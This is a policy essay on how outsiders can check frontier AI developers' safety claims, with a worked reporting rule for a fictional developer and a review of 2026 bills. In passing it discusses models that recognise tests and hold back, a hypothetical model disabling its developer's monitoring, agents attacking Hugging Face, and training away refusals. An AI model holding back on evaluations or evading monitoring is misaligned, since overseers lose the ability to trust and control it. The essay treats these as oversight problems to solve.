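Outside tests have already undermined some developers' results, including Meta's on hacking. Such tests are mainly useful for showing that a developer underestimated what its model can do. If a developer reports that its model completed 11 of 40 practice break-ins and a researcher gets the same model to complete 27, the developer's test was too weak. A result of eight would prove nothing, because the researcher may not have tried as hard.

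Claims about safeguards are easier to check. Suppose a developer reports that its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, and a researcher sends 300 new requests of the same kind and gets 12 harmful answers. If the 99% figure were right, a result at least that bad would occur less than once in 10,000 tries. One harmful answer out of 30 would tell the researcher almost nothing, since a result at least that bad would occur about a quarter of the time even if the figure were right. The developer can still reply that the researcher's requests were harder, so it helps if developers publish samples of their own test requests.

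The researcher should use an ordinary account, because a developer that knows which accounts belong to testers could give them a more cautious version of the model. This would be a cruder form of what Volkswagen's software did in the laboratory. The researcher also needs to know exactly which version of the model is answering.

Outsiders find it harder to test a model's knowledge when the model refuses to answer. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train away its refusals. For other models, the tester needs the developer to provide a version without safeguards.

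### Legal protection and access

Most developers' terms of use forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which safety testers have to do. A company can suspend a tester's account or threaten to sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2024) asks developers to promise not to do either to researchers acting in good faith. It argues that companies' own access programmes are not enough, partly because the company decides who gets in.

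*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, also recommended safe harbours for outside evaluators as part of a "trust but verify" approach. SB 53, which he signed three months after the report's publication, contains no such protection. Developers reasonably worry that criminals would pose as researchers, but a safe harbour can exclude anyone who misuses what they find or doesn't report it promptly to the company.

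The European Code goes further by requiring signatories to give independent evaluators free access to their released models, in some cases including versions with the fewest safeguards. It also bars signatories from retaliating against evaluators for good-faith testing or for publishing what they find. Signatories still set the criteria for choosing these evaluators, so they could favour friendly ones.

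### What outsiders still can't see

Even with legal protection, a researcher can't test a model that only its developer can use. Outsiders can measure a factory's air pollution from beyond its fence, but they have nothing to measure when an unreleased model writes flawed safety code inside the company. Hugging Face could detect the attack in July 2026 because it was the target.

| Claim in a safety report | What an outsider needs to check it | Can outsiders get it now? |
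|---|---|---|
| The released model refuses dangerous requests | An ordinary account and new requests | Usually, at the risk of suspension |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | A version without refusals, good tools and time | Yes for open-weight models; otherwise only if the developer agrees |
| The published score is typical of all the runs | Logs of every run | No |
| Staff monitor the models used inside the company | Internal records and interviews | No |

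Companies have good reasons to keep some of these records private, but the records would also be the clearest evidence of strategic compliance. They would show that staff ran a test five times, or that someone warned it was useless without a terminal. A researcher who gets a surprising result from a released model can at least give an auditor or an attorney general a specific reason to request the records.

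## What would an AI reporting rule built on this evidence contain, and where could it fail?

Records can settle a dispute over a company's safety report only if the company kept them, so a reporting rule has to require developers to keep useful records and require someone to check them before a dispute begins. The sample rule below is meant to do this for a fictional developer, Marlow, which has $3 billion in annual revenue and is about to release a model that may be dangerously good at hacking.

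Marlow's safety framework relies on a test of 40 practice break-ins, and Marlow tightens its safeguards when a model completes 15, 20 or 25 of them. At 20, Marlow must check the identity of every customer who wants to use the model for security work, so its sales staff would much prefer a score of 19.

### The rule and the evidence for it

The table grades the evidence for each item. In a field experiment, researchers impose a rule on randomly chosen firms. A natural experiment uses a change researchers did not control, such as the arrival of automatic monitors. A correlation shows that two things go together, but not why. "Analogy only" means that nobody has measured the effect of such a rule.

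| Item | What the rule demands | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A report on every version that customers or staff can use, covering the four dangers in the European Code | Correlation: utilities that chose what to put in a voluntary register reported cuts while their emissions rose |
| Test plan | Before testing, a filed list of tasks, tools, attempts, the exact model version, the results that would cross each threshold, and any runs already made | Analogy only in finance and pollution; correlation in medicine |
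| Minimum elicitation | A version that doesn't refuse, a terminal, ten attempts at each task, and any plainly better method that is publicly known | Correlation: European diesels met their limits on the road after regulators added a road test |
| Full results | An automatic log of every run, open to the regulator; a missing result counts as a completed break-in | Natural experiment: recorded pollution in Chinese cities jumped by about a third when monitors began to report automatically |
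| Independent repetition | An outside team, assigned at random and paid from a common fund, repeats a random 40% of the tasks with its own tools | Field experiment: false passes fell from 29% to about 5% in Gujarat, under a package of changes |
| Marked changes | A copy of the framework and the last report with every change marked; no change applies to a model already in testing | Correlation: investors overlooked changed wording in annual reports |
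| Signed statement | The chief executive and the head of testing sign, and attach any written objection from the testers | Weak correlation: bank shares rose slightly when chief executives certified the accounts |
| Confidential annex | Dangerous details go to the regulator and the outside team; the public version describes what is missing | Analogy only |
| Duty to update | A correction within 14 days of learning that a result is out of date or wrong, with a lower fine for a developer that speaks first | Correlation, and mixed: companies that confessed to pollution went on to comply better, but early warnings in finance brought more penalties |

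Much of this evidence shows that a problem exists, but not that the remedy works. For example, *Lazy Prices* is good evidence that readers miss changes in a text, but nobody has tested whether marking the changes would make them notice.

### Marlow's report

Marlow files its test plan on March 2. The plan identifies the model by a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights, and Marlow keeps a sealed copy of the model for later tests. Marlow must also disclose that its staff have already run the test twice without tools, with scores of 9 and 11. Otherwise it could practise in private and then file whichever plan produced the lowest score.

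Medical researchers have more experience with plans of this kind. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at 55 large trials of treatments for heart disease, all funded by one American government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later, when researchers had registered their main measure in advance. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because ordinary care for heart patients also improved over those years, which makes a new treatment's benefit harder to detect.

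The marked copy of Marlow's framework shows that a February edit changed the test for counting a break-in from whether the model "completes" it to whether it "reliably completes" it, which a footnote defines as succeeding in at least three attempts out of ten. The new measure may well be better, but it would cut this model's score from 19 to 12, so the change has to wait for the next model.

In late March, the model completes 18 break-ins at least once in ten attempts, and the software crashes on another three. Counting the crashes as completed would give a score of 21, which is above the threshold, so Marlow has a strong reason to rerun them. On the rerun, the model completes one of the three, and Marlow's final score is 19.

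An evaluator chosen by lot then repeats a random 16 of the 40 tasks. Suppose a skilled team could get the model to complete 24 tasks, including the 19 that Marlow found. The 16 would include at least one of the five missed tasks about 94% of the time. Repeating only 20% of the tasks, the share of readings that the colleges repeated in Gujarat, would lower that to 69%. One extra completion might be luck, so it leads to a full repetition rather than a fine. The evaluator repeats all 40 tasks, the model completes 24, and Marlow must start checking its customers. A government team later repeats some of the evaluator's work, and the evaluator's bonus depends on how closely their results agree.

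The published report gives both scores and explains that the evaluator used newer software for managing the model's attempts. One tester has objected in writing that none of the 40 tasks involves the control systems of a factory or power station. The executives who sign the report must attach this objection, and an official may find it more useful than the scores.

Two of the practice networks contain flaws that still exist in real software, so Marlow moves the details to the annex. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes a good test for such cuts. Readers of the public version should be able to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk as readers of the full version. Marlow's evaluator states whether the report passes this test.

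In August, an outside researcher gets the released model to complete 29 break-ins with a method that did not exist in March. Marlow owes no fine for its original score, but 29 is above its highest threshold, so it must bring in the next set of safeguards. It also has 14 days to correct the report and would owe a fine if it didn't.

### Where the comparison with money and pollution breaks down

Inspectors in Gujarat measured soot in milligrams, but AI risk has no comparable unit. A model that completes 24 practice break-ins isn't necessarily twice as dangerous as one that completes 12. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend, and that people agree on little about the main risks. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have federal agencies publish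 a common scale of hazard levels within six months, modelled partly on the biosafety levels for laboratories. Biosafety levels show that officials can attach precautions to rough categories without measuring risk precisely, but officials would still have to use the same doubtful evaluations to assign each AI model to a category.

The best reply is that a reporting rule doesn't need a unit of risk, because it only has to establish whether Marlow's account of its test is true and complete. Auditors can check profit even though it is also partly a matter of convention. This argument defends the reporting, but it doesn't show that 20 was the right threshold, a question nobody has adequately answered yet.

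Zou and Greenstone's team could expose misleading air data because satellite readings do not depend on the monitors on the ground. A second team testing Marlow's model would be less independent, because a model that recognizes a test and holds back may do so for both teams, and their scores will then agree. Repeat testing therefore works well against weak testing by a developer but poorly against a model that deceives its testers. Records of how the model behaves in ordinary use would help, but this problem has no adequate solution either.

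For models that only Marlow's staff use, examiners who work inside the company are probably the best substitute for outside measurement. But they could become too friendly with the company, as the operators of China's air monitors apparently did with the cities.

Security is a real reason to withhold details, but the annex mostly addresses it by letting someone other than the developer read what is missing. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would go further by requiring a developer that redacted a safety report to send the regulator an unredacted copy. For outside assessments of the very largest developers, an attorney general could challenge a redaction as too broad, and the regulator would have 30 days to decide. The remaining worry is theft, because an office that holds every developer's most dangerous findings would be a valuable target.

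The shortage of auditors is harder to solve. With three evaluators and six developers, a random draw still gives Marlow a one-in-three chance of getting its favourite, and evaluators may hope to work for a developer later. Anthropic suggests pooled funding, a waiting period before an evaluator's staff can take jobs at a developer, and public ratings of evaluators, with the best ones assigned at random in the most important cases. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, California Governor Newsom has signed SB 813, under which a state agency will designate organizations to assess new frontier models by January 2028, and AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors by January 2029. A register can exclude unqualified auditors, but it won't increase the supply of qualified ones. For a few years, the only good solution may be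 for governments to hire testers themselves, at salaries that compete with the developers'.

Tests also go out of date faster than laws. Gujarat's soot limit would have meant the same thing a year later, but Marlow's 40 break-ins may be too easy by next spring. The specimen therefore fixes the procedure and lets an outside body replace the tasks. Under the FRONTIER Act, an outside verifier must explain how it will keep its methods current, and loses its licence if they become obsolete. That is a sensible way to keep tests up to date, but it doesn't address the delay before verification starts. The regulator would have 180 days to write the rules, and the largest developers could wait a year after the first licence before hiring a verifier.

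Compliance costs are a heavier burden for small firms. If complying with the whole specimen cost $6 million a year, that would be 1.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.06% for one with $10 billion. Tiered requirements adequately address most of this problem. The FRONTIER Act requires a framework and a yearly audit from developers that, over three years, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. Outside verification starts at $5 billion of revenue and $10 billion of spending. The lower tier's low revenue threshold would cover well-funded start-ups with few sales, which avoid California's heaviest duties. Such start-ups could still avoid the upper tier, however much they spent.

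### The reasoning behind "trust but verify"

California had considered reasons for choosing a much lighter rule than the specimen. Bommasani and colleagues start from the fact that companies know far more about their models than lawmakers do and have not settled on what they should make public. They add that the science of testing AI is young. They argue that lawmakers can't wait for randomized trials and should also draw on history, simulations and careful reasoning about where the technology may go. In case studies that include consumer products and energy, they find that governments did best when they used industry's expertise and could check its claims independently.

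They conclude in their report that early rules should produce evidence for later ones, and that lawmakers should choose them carefully because the first design tends to shape everything built on it. They endorsed no particular bill, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 as an attempt to carry out their recommendations, with a "very light-touch approach".

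*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written a year after SB 53 passed, is a guide to putting such laws into practice. Scott Singer led the report for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by making companies disclose how they manage risk and having public bodies verify what they claim. Much depends on choices that sound administrative, such as how detailed a framework has to be and which incident reports officials read first.

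The argument for gathering evidence early is convincing, but the claim that SB 53 empowers the state to verify seems overstated. Without an auditor or regular access to the tests on a released model, officials will mostly collect evidence about what companies choose to write. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs more outside evaluators, fuller information on serious incidents, and a response to AI that automates its own development.

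The report's list of contributors shows how small the field is. One of the writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the earlier California report, is now at Anthropic. Another works for the state office that receives SB 53's incident reports, and one of the advisers has joined OpenAI. This doesn't discredit the report, but a state will have to recruit independent auditors from the same few people.

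### What the companies propose

OpenAI asked California in August to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, a month after its own agents attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would have to monitor such models for conduct that could get past "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This would close the gap that left the Hugging Face attack outside the law. But it would not cover a model that broke into its own developer's systems and switched off the monitoring, because no third party would be harmed, although that might be the more alarming event. Marlow's duty to report on models that only its staff use would cover both cases.

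The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticized an earlier OpenAI plan for federal rules more sharply. It found that OpenAI had specified in far more detail how federal law would override state law than how anyone would measure danger, set thresholds or create the assessors, and that most of the machinery "has yet to be built".

Anthropic's June framework is the closest of the company proposals to the specimen. Besides the random assignment of evaluators, it calls for:

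- a public risk report every six months, covering any internal model that is substantially riskier than the released ones
- a yearly certificate of compliance, with fines for material misrepresentation
- fines that rise with worldwide revenue and with repeated violations
- protection for contractors as well as employees who report concerns

It doesn't ask developers to file a test plan in advance, and many of its stronger ideas are suggestions.

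The draft bill that Anthropic later circulated in Congress was less popular. Evaluators would reportedly register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*). This safeguard, which Illinois also has, still lets a developer replace a critical evaluator the next year. Hashim (2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. A company spokesperson said the draft represented the June framework's proposals. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

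Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for more in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He would give the government power to block risky training, put evaluators inside the companies, and have developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would support the specimen rule by giving outside teams time to repeat tests, which a developer in a hurry has reason to deny them.

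### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table also includes Anthropic's draft. The table's entries for the FRONTIER Act come from the July text, which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised.

| | Who checks the developer | When the government could stop a model |
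|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A yearly auditor; for the largest developers, also a licensed verifier that reports at least every six months | When the Commerce Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Before release, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the company, who test models before internal use or release | When a model seems unacceptably dangerous |
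| Anthropic's draft bill | Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | When a foreseeable, imminent risk exceeds 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |

The FRONTIER Act covers reporting in the most detail. Its verifier would judge whether a developer's plan is adequate, which the Illinois auditor doesn't have to do. The verifier would send its findings to the regulator and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften them first. If an earlier finding no longer held, the verifier would have seven days to report that. The regulator could also order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" a finding, which amounts to a backcheck, although the bill doesn't require random ones.

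The fines could also exceed what a developer gains from a misleading report. The maximum is $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day that a violation continues counts separately. If a misleading report stood for a year, the maximum fine would be $365 million. A month's head start was worth about $17 million to the developer with $10 billion in revenue, so a 10% chance of paying the maximum would outweigh the gain. However, a court might decide that a developer makes a misleading statement only once, on the day of publication. The ban also covers only statements that the developer knows to be inaccurate or to give a false impression, so a developer could benefit from asking its testers fewer questions. The specimen's signed statement, with the testers' objections attached, would make it harder for the developer to claim that it didn't know.

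The bill is weakest on the verifier's incentives. The developer chooses the verifier. If a catastrophe follows, nobody can sue the verifier except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. The verifier mainly risks losing its licence, which the regulator must revoke if a model it approved proves inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the fault and recommended an adequate fix. A cautious verifier might respond by listing every weakness it can imagine, much as food companies over-declared sesame. The verifier must also judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and no instrument exists for that calculation.

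The SAFE AI Act avoids the problem of client-paid auditors by having the government test models itself. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Because a bad test result could then block a launch, developers would gain more from a favourable number, which makes the specimen's checks on testing more necessary.

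None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, praised the safety provisions of an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, but judged it harmful on balance because it would have displaced so many state laws. Leaving the states free also lets them try different designs, as California may soon do again. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reports on the Assure Act, a new bill that would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development.

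### The case for lighter rules

Only one of the specimen's nine items rests on a field experiment, and that experiment took place in factories that had to meet a government limit. A legislator could reasonably doubt that this evidence justifies nine new duties on a technology that may be quite different in two years. The evidence dilemma is a reason for restraint as well as for action, and rules written around today's tests could remain in force after they stop being useful.

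Detailed rules might also draw Marlow's best hackers away from looking for unlisted dangers. The tester who noticed the missing control systems found something that the filed plan did not require anyone to look for.

A reporting rule would also affect competition and cost. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act wanted uniform national standards partly to avoid a patchwork of state rules, and Representative Scott Franklin argued that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A developer that reported separately to California, New York, Illinois and the European Union might spend heavily on producing four versions of the same facts. OpenAI supports compulsory outside audits (CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Its support may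 be sincere, but large companies can also afford audits more easily than their smaller rivals.

The lightest alternative would ban false statements, protect people who report them and let the courts deal with any harm. It would cost little and leave developers free to improve their tests. But courts act after the event, and the damages from a catastrophe could exceed what any developer could pay. It would also remain very hard to challenge a weak test if its score were reported accurately.

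A legislature persuaded by these objections could still start by requiring developers to keep a sealed copy of each model and an automatic log of every test run. Keeping these records takes little staff time, and nobody can recreate them later. The legislature could also have outsiders repeat randomly chosen tests for the largest developers only, publish the gap between each developer's score and the repeated one, and let the duty expire after three years unless lawmakers renewed it. If 30 models a year each went through ten tests, and outsiders repeated 40% of them, officials would have about 360 pairs of scores after three years. If the gaps were small, lawmakers would have a good reason to let the rule lapse.
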